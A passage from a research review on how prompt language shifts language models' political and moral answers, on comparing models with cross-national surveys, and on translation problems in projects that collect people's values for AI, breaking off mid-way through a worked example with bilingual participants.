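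The 14 languages form 91 pairs. For the larger of two Aya Expanse models, 53 pairs differed significantly on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis, compared with 16 and 13 for the smallest Qwen 3 model. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that larger models' political positions differ more between languages. However, their plots show that the larger Aya model's positions are close together in most languages. If a larger model answers more consistently across the 11 instructions, a statistical test will detect smaller differences, so the number of significant pairs is a poor guide to how far apart the model's positions are in different languages.

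Studies that use the same questionnaire can also disagree about the direction in which a language shifts a model's answers. Gurgurov and colleagues found that English generally gave the most left-wing and libertarian answers. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) covers another set of models, including GPT-5 and Claude, in more than 30 languages. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, its English answers were slightly more conservative on the economic axis than those in other European languages.

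The main counter-example is *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025). They required models to agree or disagree with 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The statements came from European voting advice applications, which are websites that compare a user's opinions with the positions of political parties. They began with 15 models and kept the six that answered consistently enough when the prompt wording varied.

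Overall, answers in the other four languages did not differ significantly from answers in English, but there were differences in a few policy areas. For example, answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more favourable to environmental protection than answers in English.

The difference between this result and that of Levy Yeyati and colleagues more likely comes from the instrument and the analysis than from the models. Both studies included GPT-3.5, the model that moved nearly five units between English and French on the Political Compass, though perhaps not the same version. The choice of languages can't explain the difference, since both studies covered English, Spanish and French.

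Many Political Compass statements are broad and open to interpretation, so a translator has more room to change their meaning than with a voting advice statement, which concerns a policy. The voting advice statements also came from several countries, so English was not always the source language, and translation errors would be spread across the five languages instead of separating English from the rest. The answer format matters too, because a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree" changes a Political Compass score but would not be recorded if the only choices were agreeing and disagreeing.

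Some of Weeber and colleagues' decisions also made them less likely to find differences. They excluded models that changed their answers when the prompt wording changed, and these may also be the models that change their answers when the language does. One of their statistical tests treated answers to the same statements in different languages as separate samples, which makes real differences harder to detect.

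A second experiment gives better evidence that language matters little in this setting. Weeber and colleagues used only English party manifestos to train two small models to take more left-wing or more right-wing positions. The models' positions shifted almost as much in the other four languages as in English. These models therefore do not seem to have separate political opinions in each language.

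This may not apply to other languages. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian departed most from the general pattern in the study by Gurgurov and colleagues, and none of them was among Weeber's five languages. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports that answers to the Political Compass varied more in five Pakistani languages than in English. Models are usually trained on less text in such languages, so they may misunderstand some of the statements. Gurgurov's smaller Llama model, for instance, failed to give a usable answer far more often in Russian than in English.

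### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A model that receives a question in Chinese normally also reasons in Chinese, so testing it in two languages changes the input language and the reasoning language together. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two. In one of their examples, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it read the story in English but supported them when it read it in Chinese.

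The researchers used 847 moral dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum, where readers vote on whether the narrator is in the wrong, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. They translated each set into the other language and ran nine models in four conditions, combining a story in English or Chinese with reasoning in English or Chinese. The table shows how often Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, blamed the narrator of the Reddit stories.

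| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

The story text is the same within each row, so its translation can't explain the fall of 21 to 27 points from left to right. Changing the story's language, which means moving up or down a column, changed the result by less than 3 points. For a single model, the effect of the reasoning language is the average size of the two differences across the rows, and the effect of the story language is the average size of the two differences down the columns.

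Ernie is the extreme case. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average effect of 7.2 percentage points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the story language on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese ones. The blame rates they list for each model give different average effects, about 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. By either calculation, the reasoning language has the larger effect on both sets of dilemmas, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

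The pattern also looks different when the researchers count individual verdicts. The language of the story changed about as many verdicts as the language of the reasoning, and considerably more for four models on the Chinese dilemmas. Depending on the model and dataset, between 0.56 and 1.15 verdicts changed with the language of the reasoning for every one that changed with the language of the story. The changes caused by the language of the story often went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the totals, while reasoning in Chinese tended to make verdicts more lenient. Comparing only the overall blame rate in two languages will therefore miss many reversed verdicts.

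### Checking the translated dilemmas

Li and colleagues had language models translate the stories, with instructions to adapt cultural details where appropriate. They used software to measure how similar the originals and translations were in meaning. Five language models also rated the moral content of each version, and the ratings of the originals and translations correlated at 0.89 for the Reddit stories and 0.83 for the Chinese ones. Two bilingual people checked a sample.

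Some changes could still have affected the verdicts. In one Reddit post, the narrator complains that her sister-in-law, the oldest of four siblings, still lives at home with her mother, who pays many of her bills. In the Chinese version, the woman is around sixty and "lies flat", slang for giving up on ambition. The English sentence does not mention her age or call her idle, so Chinese readers might find the complaint more reasonable.

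The researchers then retranslated the Reddit dilemmas with Google Translate and repeated the four conditions with eight models. The average effects were 7.8 points for the reasoning language and 3.4 for the story language, close to the original result. The gap between the two effects came mainly from three models, Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron. The effects were about equal for four others, and the story language mattered slightly more for Claude.

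The new translation also narrowed the overall gap between reading and reasoning in English and doing both in Chinese from 5.6 points to 2.6. The reduction could be due to chance, but it is large enough that the first translation may have caused part of the original gap.

Changing the reasoning language has its own problems. The researchers told the models, for example, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which assigns a role as well as a language. When they asked a model to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Some Chinese models mostly did not follow the instruction to reason in English. Reasoning in Chinese was also about a quarter as long as reasoning in English, and models with shorter reasoning tended to be more lenient. The instruction also controls only the reasoning a model writes out, which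 may not match the computation behind its verdict.

### Which questions change

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three of their four collections were translations. For the fourth, other researchers had gathered dilemmas and verdicts separately in each language, so translation errors could not explain differences between languages. The models' verdicts there still matched the human ones much better in English (0.75, where 1 is a perfect match) than in Hindi (0.32). People may also disagree more about some dilemmas than others, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the models have different values in Hindi.

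The values a dilemma brought up affected the models' verdicts differently across languages. Wording that suggested loyalty made the models more likely to call an action permissible in Hindi, but less likely to in English, Chinese and Russian. Wording that suggested authority made them more likely to do so in Spanish and Arabic, but less likely to in English, Chinese and Russian. To identify such wording, Farid and colleagues used an English list of morally loaded words and translations of it. A word on the Hindi list may not have the same associations as its English original, so some of these differences could come from the translated lists.

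The models' explanations were more alike across languages than their verdicts were. Qwen3.5-27B, the best-performing model, argued mostly from consequences in five of the six languages, but in Hindi it argued more often from duty. A model can therefore use the same kind of argument in two languages and still reach different conclusions.

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 values promoted in China, such as patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They wrote 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese, each with one option that upheld a value and one that went against it. They translated the dilemmas into five languages, and language students checked the translations. Qwen3-8B's average support for the 12 values ranged from 89.0 in Chinese to 93.7 in English, on what appears to be a 100-point scale, across the four languages with published averages. Mistral-7B's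 average varied much more, from 63.6 in Chinese to 91.4 in Russian.

All the models received the same texts, so a poor translation would probably have affected Qwen as well. Mistral-7B scored lowest in Chinese, the language the researchers wrote the dilemmas in, so a bad translation can't explain that score. Its training data was mainly English, and it may understand Chinese less well. Qwen models supported freedom less strongly than Llama-8B did, which is a difference between models rather than languages.

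### Older and newer models

Many of these results come from older models. GPT-3.5, which shows the largest shifts on the Political Compass, dates from before 2024, and the six models that Weeber and colleagues kept date from 2024 or earlier. The nine models in Li and colleagues' experiment are mostly from 2025. Farid and colleagues included Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, which came out in 2026, but only in versions small enough for other researchers to run themselves. None of the studies includes the most capable models available in autumn 2026.

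The newest model in the three-language study, GPT-5.2, was far less affected by language than GPT-3.5. Its economic position in Spanish was within 0.3 units of its English position with both the official and the machine translation, and a shift appeared only after the researchers reworded the questions. In French it was 1.7 units further left than in English with the official translation and 1.6 with the machine translation, so the French shift is unlikely to come from one translator's choices. The French gap grew to 3.1 units when the researchers reworded the questions in both languages.

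Newer models are not steadier in every language. In French, GPT-4o moved less than GPT-5.2 on the economic axis, by 0.9 units, but more on the social axis, by 2.4 units compared with 0.8. Providers can also change a model without renaming it, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues recorded the exact version that gave each answer.

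## Can national surveys serve as a yardstick for models across languages?

Comparing a model's answers in two languages shows whether they differ, but not whose opinions they resemble. To find that out, researchers need human answers to the same questions, which they usually take from cross-national surveys. They ask a model the survey questions, in English or in a local language, and measure how far its answers are from those of each country's respondents.

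### Measuring similarity to a country

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for comparing models with national surveys. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's global surveys and the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They recorded the probability that one of the company's models gave to each answer option, then compared these probabilities with the shares of a country's respondents who had chosen each option. The similarity score for a question is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, so identical distributions score 1. A country's overall score is the average over the questions.

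One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everyone else in both countries had chosen democracy, the similarity score for this question would be about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia.

When asked in English, the model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because most of the training text and human feedback was in English. Shared wording may also have contributed, since most respondents in the English-speaking countries answered the same English text as the model, while people elsewhere answered a translation. But shared wording can't explain why the model was also close to some South American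 countries.

The researchers asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, a condition they called linguistic prompting, but this did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Even in Russian, its answers remained closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Naming a country in an English prompt had a larger effect, but it could produce a caricature of that country's views. When the researchers asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians chose that answer.

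The surveys' own translations were not available for every question, so a language model translated the questions and native speakers on the team checked the results. The tested model therefore didn't answer the same Russian text as the Russian respondents. The experiment also covered only one model, from 2023.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Newer research has tested much more capable models with a survey's own translations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) takes its human data from the Global Study of Everyday Norms. In 2023 and 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies used 41 translations of an English questionnaire to rate 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario, such as bargaining in a restaurant, combined one of 15 behaviours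 with one of 10 situations.

The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give, rather than to state their own views. They repeated each request five times. The estimates test what a model knows about a society, which is easier to check against a survey than the model's own values.

The models estimated well which behaviours are acceptable in general. Within a society, their estimates for the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87. They did much worse on differences between societies, which they understated. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues compared the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies with that of the survey averages. On average, the models' standard deviation was only 43% to 49% of the surveys'.

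The models also had trouble identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey averages across societies was only 0.23–0.33. If the ratings follow bell curves, a model with such a correlation would put two randomly chosen societies in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting for random error in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations to only 0.26–0.40.

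Results varied a lot by behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.07 for talking. Models did better on behaviours that respondents thought others might object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity than over ordinary behaviour.

### The same task in local languages

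Because respondents had answered in their own languages, the researchers repeated the task using the survey's translations for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The table shows how much of the measured variation between societies each model reproduced, and its average correlation with the survey across societies.

| Model | Variation, English | Variation, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
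|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 72% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Using local languages improved both measures, but the correlations remained low. Claude's variation doubled but its correlation barely rose, so much of the added variation did not match the differences in the survey.

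One possible reason is that the language of the prompt affects how a model uses the scale, whichever society the question is about. Suppose a model gives lower ratings whenever the prompt is in Turkish. If researchers ask about Turkey in Turkish and about Germany in German, Turkey will look stricter even if the model knows nothing about either country. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Among the Turkish prompts, a general effect of Turkish shifts all four ratings and creates no difference between the countries.

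| Share of the measured variation reproduced | All four societies in English | All four in the same other language (average) | Each society in its own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 46% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 36% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 64% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 51% | 65% |

GPT-5.4's variation doubled only when it was prompted in each society's own language. The model may use the scale differently in different languages, or it may recall more about Turkey when it reads Turkish. Real knowledge should bring the estimates closer to the survey, so the researchers calculated a slope that would be 1 if a model fully reproduced the measured differences and 0 if its estimates were unrelated to them. When local languages replaced English, the slope rose from 0.21 to 0.36 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.48 to 0.53 for Gemini, hardly changed for Claude, and fell from 0.35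 to 0.28 for GPT-5. None of these changes was clearly larger than its standard error, so there is little evidence that local languages brought out more accurate knowledge.

Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia was a cleaner test, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Translation can't explain a difference between their ratings, and a model can't use the language of the prompt to tell the two countries apart. None of the four models reproduced the measured differences. The slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic.

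The test covers only one pair of countries and at most 30 scenarios. In Saudi Arabia, the survey did not ask about kissing, the behaviour that models usually estimate best. Both samples were convenience samples, so part of the measured difference may come from who took part.

### Why studies of local languages disagree

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, reached a more favourable conclusion than Durmus and colleagues. They asked eight models 144 WVS questions and found that using the language of a country's questionnaire brought the answers closer to that country's opinions in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, for example, the average similarity score rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, where 1 is a perfect match.

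These gains are small. Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person raised the score just as much, to 0.836. For Germany, prompting in German and telling the models in English to answer as a German each raised the score from 0.841 to 0.861. Combining the two raised it further, to 0.859 for China and 0.877 for Germany.

The two studies also used different methods. Liu and colleagues took the wording from the WVS's own questionnaires, asked each model to state what percentage would choose each option, and counted any move towards a country as a success. Durmus and colleagues used machine translations, read the probabilities directly from the model, and emphasised which countries were closest. These two ways of judging a model can give different results, because a model could move some way towards Russian opinion when it reads Russian and still be nearer to American opinion.

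Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2026), whom Eriksson and colleagues cite, found that prompting in a local language can affect the values a model expresses without necessarily overcoming its cultural defaults. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. But when the models' ratings were compared with actual survey responses, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model. The models' defaults were therefore closer to their own estimates of American opinion than to actual American opinion.

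Technical choices can have a larger effect than language. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models WVS questions in English, German and Czech and measured the average squared difference between their answers and a population's, with answers scaled from 0 to 1. One version of Mistral, reasoning before it answered, was 0.022 from American opinion when the researcher averaged over sampled answers and 0.188 when the model always gave the single most probable text. Western populations differ from one another by 0.009 to 0.024, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. Depending on one setting, a researcher could report that Mistral is as close to Americans as another Western public is, or further from them than Iranians are from Germans.

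A model can closely match a population's average answers and still miss important relationships between answers to different questions. For example, people who want religion to have a stronger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations across all pairs of questions. Human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95 on this measure, while Mistral differed from Americans by 1.62 in the setting that brought its average answers so close to theirs.

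### Whether the answers measure a value

All of these comparisons assume that a model's answer to a value question reflects something stable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this for the ten questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map, using 12 models and only English prompts. They measured three kinds of variation, each as a standard deviation:

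- σ_seed is how much a model's answers vary when the researchers repeat an identical prompt.
- σ_prompt is how much they vary across 30 versions of the instructions, such as a neutral, friendly or combative tone.
- σ_culture is how much the average answers differ between the 12 models.

They then combined them into a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

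Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.8 points between repetitions and by 1.0 point between instructions, while models typically differ from each other by 1.5 points. The ratio of noise to the difference between models is then (0.8 + 1.0) / 1.5 = 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in a single model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries. A few models refused to answer certain questions. Llama 3.1-8B, for instance, never answered those on homosexuality and abortion, so the researchers could not place it on the map.

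The 42% figure depends on how the sources of variation are combined. Statisticians usually combine independent sources by adding their squares and taking the square root, which would give 0.85 instead of 1.2 in the example. Nguyen and Ahmad chose simple addition as a conservative upper limit on the noise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, their setup recorded no variation between repetitions, so its ratios are probably too low. Despite its name, σ_culture measures differences between models, not between countries.

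The researchers also found that wording affected the ratio. They first asked about "the role of God", partly because one model sometimes refused the survey's own question about how important God is. The typical ratio with their wording was 1.45, the highest of the ten questions, and it fell to 0.95 when they restored the original.

A low ratio doesn't show that an answer reflects a value, because a model that chose the same number whatever the question would be perfectly consistent. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire, and five models gave the same answer to every item.

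The questionnaire contains items worded for a trait and items worded against it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is worded for the trait and "I keep my cool" against it. Anyone who agrees with both probably has a bias towards agreeing. With F as the average answer to items worded for the trait, R as the average answer to items worded against it and m as the midpoint of the scale, the researchers estimate the trait and this bias as follows:

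trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

The table applies these formulas to two invented respondents on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Items for the trait (F) | Items against the trait (R) | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A model that tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

A questionnaire with only the first type of item would give both respondents a neuroticism score of 4.

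Among 20,993 people, average answers to items for a trait and items against it correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait. People who agreed with one type tended to disagree with the other, as they should. Among the 56 models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed with one type also tended to agree with the other. Meyer and colleagues estimate that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so a general habit of pleasing the user doesn't explain the pattern.

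These percentages describe only the differences between models. If developers had trained all models to be equally agreeable, the remaining differences could be mostly bias even though every model responded to the questions' content. But the estimated traits should then lie clearly above or below the midpoint, and Meyer and colleagues found that they clustered around it.

More capable models were less biased. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, were about as biased as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. The study covered personality and attitudes to risk, so value questions may not give the same result. But a similar bias could distort answers to the WVS, which asks whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable on scales that all run from "never" to "always".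 A model that tends to choose high numbers would appear tolerant on all three.

Questionnaires with opposing items solve this only if researchers score them correctly. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, corrects a mistake in its earlier version. The answers to the 13 reverse-worded items were already flipped in the human data, so that a high number always meant a positive attitude, but the researchers had not flipped the models' answers. A model and a person with the same positive attitude therefore received opposite scores, which roughly doubled the apparent gap on those items.

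Other evidence on whether human scales work for models is mixed. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which the values that models expressed correlated only weakly, at 0.3 or less, with their choices or their ratings of actions. But it also cites work by Rozen and colleagues in which some prompts produced the circular arrangement of values that Schwartz's theory predicts.

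Didenko and colleagues compare models with one another instead of with a population. They wrote short scenarios with two defensible choices and gave them to 11 models in both English and Russian. The models' ranking was largely stable across languages, even though changes in how the researchers administered the test could shift scores by more than 20% of the scale. But the option that counted towards a high score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify automatically, and the order of the options never changed. A model that tended to pick the second option regardless of its content would therefore score high in both languages. The researchers acknowledge this problem and plan to repeat the test with the order reversed.

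### Errors in the survey and in the model

The measured distance between a model and a country can be wrong because of the human data, the model's answers or both. A model that approved of army rule as strongly as Vietnam's respondents did in 2001 would be matching answers to a mistranslated question. A model that rejected army rule in English might look far from Vietnamese opinion but be close to it. Inglehart and Welzel's map, which many researchers use to place models among countries, relies on WVS items whose scales have failed tests of comparability between countries.

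These errors can also make a model seem closer to local opinion when it is asked in the local language. Suppose that people in a country would average 5 on an accurately translated ten-point tolerance question, but the official translation sounds harsher and lowers their average to 4. If a model answers 7 in English, the measured gap is 3 points instead of the true 2. If the harsher translation also lowers the model's answer by a point, the gap in the local language is 2. Researchers might conclude that the language had brought out the country's values, even though the model had only reacted to the same bad translation.

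In this example, the local questionnaire gives the right gap because the error is the same on both sides and cancels out. That is a good reason to give a model the text that respondents answered. But the error cancels only if models react to wording as people do, and Meyer and colleagues cite research in which models reacted to reworded items differently from people. If the harsh phrase left the model's answer at 7, the gap would still be 3 points, and if it lowered the answer by 3 points, the gap would disappear.

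The everyday norms survey could have similar translation errors, and its reliability check can't detect them. Eriksson and colleagues split each society's respondents in half to estimate the random error in the averages. Both halves got the same translation, so a mistake in it would count as a real difference between societies. Some of the variation the models missed may therefore not be cultural.

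Translation is unlikely to explain most of why the models show smaller differences between societies than the survey does. After the correction for random error, the models reproduced about half of the standard deviation between societies, which is a quarter of the variance. For the models to be right about the size of the differences, survey errors would have to account for the other three quarters of the variance. Society averages for three values in the same survey also correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from the WVS and the European Values Study. Different teams translated those surveys, so they are unlikely to share many mistakes.

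Another weakness is that the samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. However, the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for all respondents, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates.

The 90 societies shared 41 questionnaires, so the same data should allow many more comparisons like the one between Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

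## What can projects that collect people's values for AI do about translation?

Projects that ask people directly how AI should behave write their own questions, so they can correct the wording before anyone answers, whereas researchers who compare models with the World Values Survey have to accept its translations. But many of these projects also ask people to choose between several chatbot responses, so translators have to preserve the tone of whole paragraphs as well as the meaning of a question.

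### How the projects made their versions

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that the AI company Meta ran in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For the first, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four responses to each. Professional translators worked from the English and left out a few requests that did not transfer, such as one about getting a good score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

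In the second study, 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons of AI responses, which form the Community Alignment dataset. Developers can train models on such data, so translation could affect how a model behaves. Professionals translated 1,146 prepared requests, but Meta's model Llama wrote the responses, apparently directly in each language. All participants received instructions in English, and those who explained their choices had to do so in English. Zhang and colleagues warn that the preferences may not represent people who speak no English.

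*REALITYTEST* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines how people find out whether they are talking to an AI. It doesn't study values, but it documents its translation in unusual detail. The 784 participants, from 49 countries, read short scenarios that ended with a message from someone who might be an AI. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate the scenarios from English. They rejected GPT-4o because its translations of the final messages differed too much from the originals.

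An author fluent in French read the first French drafts and found that they lost the conversational tone. The team then gave the model separate instructions for each part of the text. For the final message, it had to write what a native speaker would say. The model also translated everything back into English without seeing the original, and an author reviewed the result.

At the end, participants rated how easy the scenarios were to understand and how often the wording seemed awkward or confusing. Only 2.2% of the ratings for understanding were low, with no clear difference between languages. Complaints about wording were more common in Chinese (18.9%) and Hindi (13.3%) than in English, French and Spanish (6.7% to 9.0%). The English participants read the original text, so their complaints give a baseline. Some of the extra complaints in Chinese may be due to the readers, because only 49%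 of that group used mainly Mandarin and more than half lived in Canada or the United Kingdom. The two questions also can't catch a mistranslation that reads smoothly, as "the role of the military" probably did to Vietnamese respondents.

The third project is *Global Dialogues*, in which the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project holds regular online conversations about AI with people around the world. Remesh runs the discussion platform and Prolific recruits the participants. In a Prolific case study, *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, Banks (2025) reports that about 1,000 people from more than 70 countries take part in each round. Software translates the questions, and people then adapt them to each culture. The first round began with a pilot of 20 participants. If they were spread evenly over seven languages, each language had about three, and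 there was about a 50% chance that a misreading that affects one person in five would affect none of the three.

Participants in these dialogues also write their own statements and vote on other people's. Remesh translates the statements live, so nobody can check their wording in advance. According to the Remesh help page *multi language conversation*, the platform also translates the answers into one primary language for moderators and analysts.

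| Project | Languages | Translators | Checks with participants | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's survey | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Professionals | Earlier study of which values mattered to people | Requests and responses |
| Community Alignment | The same five | Professionals for prepared requests | Attention tests, written reasons for choices | Full dataset |
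| RealityTest | English, Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish, French | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ease of understanding, awkward wording | Translation instructions, participants' questions |
| Global Dialogues | Seven | Software and human adapters | Timing, question flow, technical integration | Participants' data |

Researchers prepared the translations more carefully for an earlier survey of opinions on AI, reported in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020). The research company Ipsos questioned 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. The researchers worked with cApStAn, the company that checks translations for the European Social Survey, to write a style guide and notes on each question for every language. These fixed the translation of key terms and standard answer scales. The researchers then reviewed the full translation and had it revised several times. Fixed terms keep a questionnaire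 consistent, but a badly chosen one affects every question that uses it. The pilot, with 1,300 people in the United States, tested only the English questions.

The Moral Machine experiment depended less on words. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages through a website about self-driving cars. Visitors saw drawings of unavoidable accidents and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Drawings leave less to translate, but people in every country still have to recognize a figure meant to be a doctor or a criminal.

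### Translating responses that people rate

Translators from English into many languages have to choose between a formal and an informal "you". Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that mentions their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose that in French the religious reply uses the formal *vous* and the secular one uses the informal *tu*. Some people will choose the more polite reply, or the warmer one, whatever they think about religion. In Meta's survey, that choice would still count towards their score on a scale from traditional to secular values.

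Back-translation can't reveal this problem, because *tu* and *vous* both come back as "you". In the RealityTest study, someone had to read the French to notice the loss of tone. Humour is also difficult to translate. One model response printed by Zhang and colleagues begins "Heck yeah, procrastination station!", and a translator who can't find an equivalent rhyme will probably write something duller. Fewer people may then choose that response, even if they like its attitude to work.

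Some evidence suggests that translation preserved the values in Meta's responses. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two responses better expressed a given value and compared its answers with their own labels. Depending on the language, GPT-4o matched the labels 80% to 84% of the time on traditional versus secular values and 88% to 91% on the other main dimension. If translation had blurred the contrast between responses in one language, agreement should have been lower there. But GPT-4o was asked only about values, so the test would not show whether a translated response sounded cold or rude.

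A project can avoid stiff translations by having a model write new responses in each language, as Meta apparently did for Community Alignment. The French and Hindi responses may then sound more natural, but French and Indian participants are no longer choosing between the same responses. If more French than Indian participants choose the secular response, the reason may be that it is better written in French. Translated responses are therefore better for comparing countries, and new ones are better for training a model to write well in each language.

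### What each remedy assumes

Difficult phrases are easiest to fix before the final translation. An AI project could borrow the European Social Survey's practice of advance translation, in which a draft is translated to find problems, and include the chatbot responses in it. The English writers can then remove puns, idioms and anything that depends on one country's institutions. This works only if the simpler text still covers what the project is meant to measure. People may also judge bland responses differently from the livelier ones a real chatbot gives.

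Using several items for each value limits the damage from a single translation error. Of the 60 sets of responses in Meta's survey, 42 were about its two main dimensions. If each dimension had 21 sets, a mistranslation that moved everyone in France from the balanced response to the secular one in a single set would raise the French average by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This protection depends on errors being independent, because a translator who made every secular response a little warmer than its religious counterpart would shift all 21 sets in the same direction.

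When several items measure the same value, researchers can also drop an item that gives odd results in one language, or let it differ in that language (partial invariance), provided that the other items are sound and the odd result comes from the translation. Many AI projects ask about each issue only once, so they can't do this.

Projects can also commission two independent translations into a language and give each to a random half of the participants in that language. This needs no extra participants. If the two halves' answers differ by much more than chance would produce, the wording matters. But with 500 people in each half, chance can produce a gap of about 6 percentage points, so the test only detects larger effects. It also can't detect a flaw that both translations share, which is more likely if they come from similar software. The RealityTest researchers had translations from two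 models and chose between them by reading, but they could have given both to participants.

Web probing of a subsample can reveal misreadings that every translator shares, if people can describe how they understood the text. Community Alignment already has similar material, because participants explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. One participant preferred a response for its "measured advice", which is partly a comment on tone. Researchers could count how often people in each language mention politeness or warmth. But the explanations are all in English, so they may lose some of what people noticed in Hindi or Portuguese.

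Projects can also compare groups who answered in the same language, such as younger and older people in Brazil, instead of comparing averages between languages. This assumes that the translation shifts both groups' answers equally, which fails if, for example, older people are more likely to misunderstand a technical term. The main finding of Meta's survey uses this safer kind of comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that people within each country differ substantially in the values they prefer, whereas the two main dimensions explain little of the variation between countries.

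These remedies don't show how much of a particular gap between two countries comes from differences between the two language versions. To estimate that, researchers need people who can answer both versions.

### A worked example with bilingual participants

In an invented example, a project asks 1,000 people in each of two countries whether an AI assistant should follow a user's instructions even when it expects the user to regret them. In Country A, 58% agree, and in Country B, 46% do. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who agree and n is the number of people, which gives about 1.6 points for each country. For the 12-point gap, it is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 16 points.

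The project then recruits 400 people who speak both languages. Each answers both versions, two weeks apart, with a random half starting in each language.

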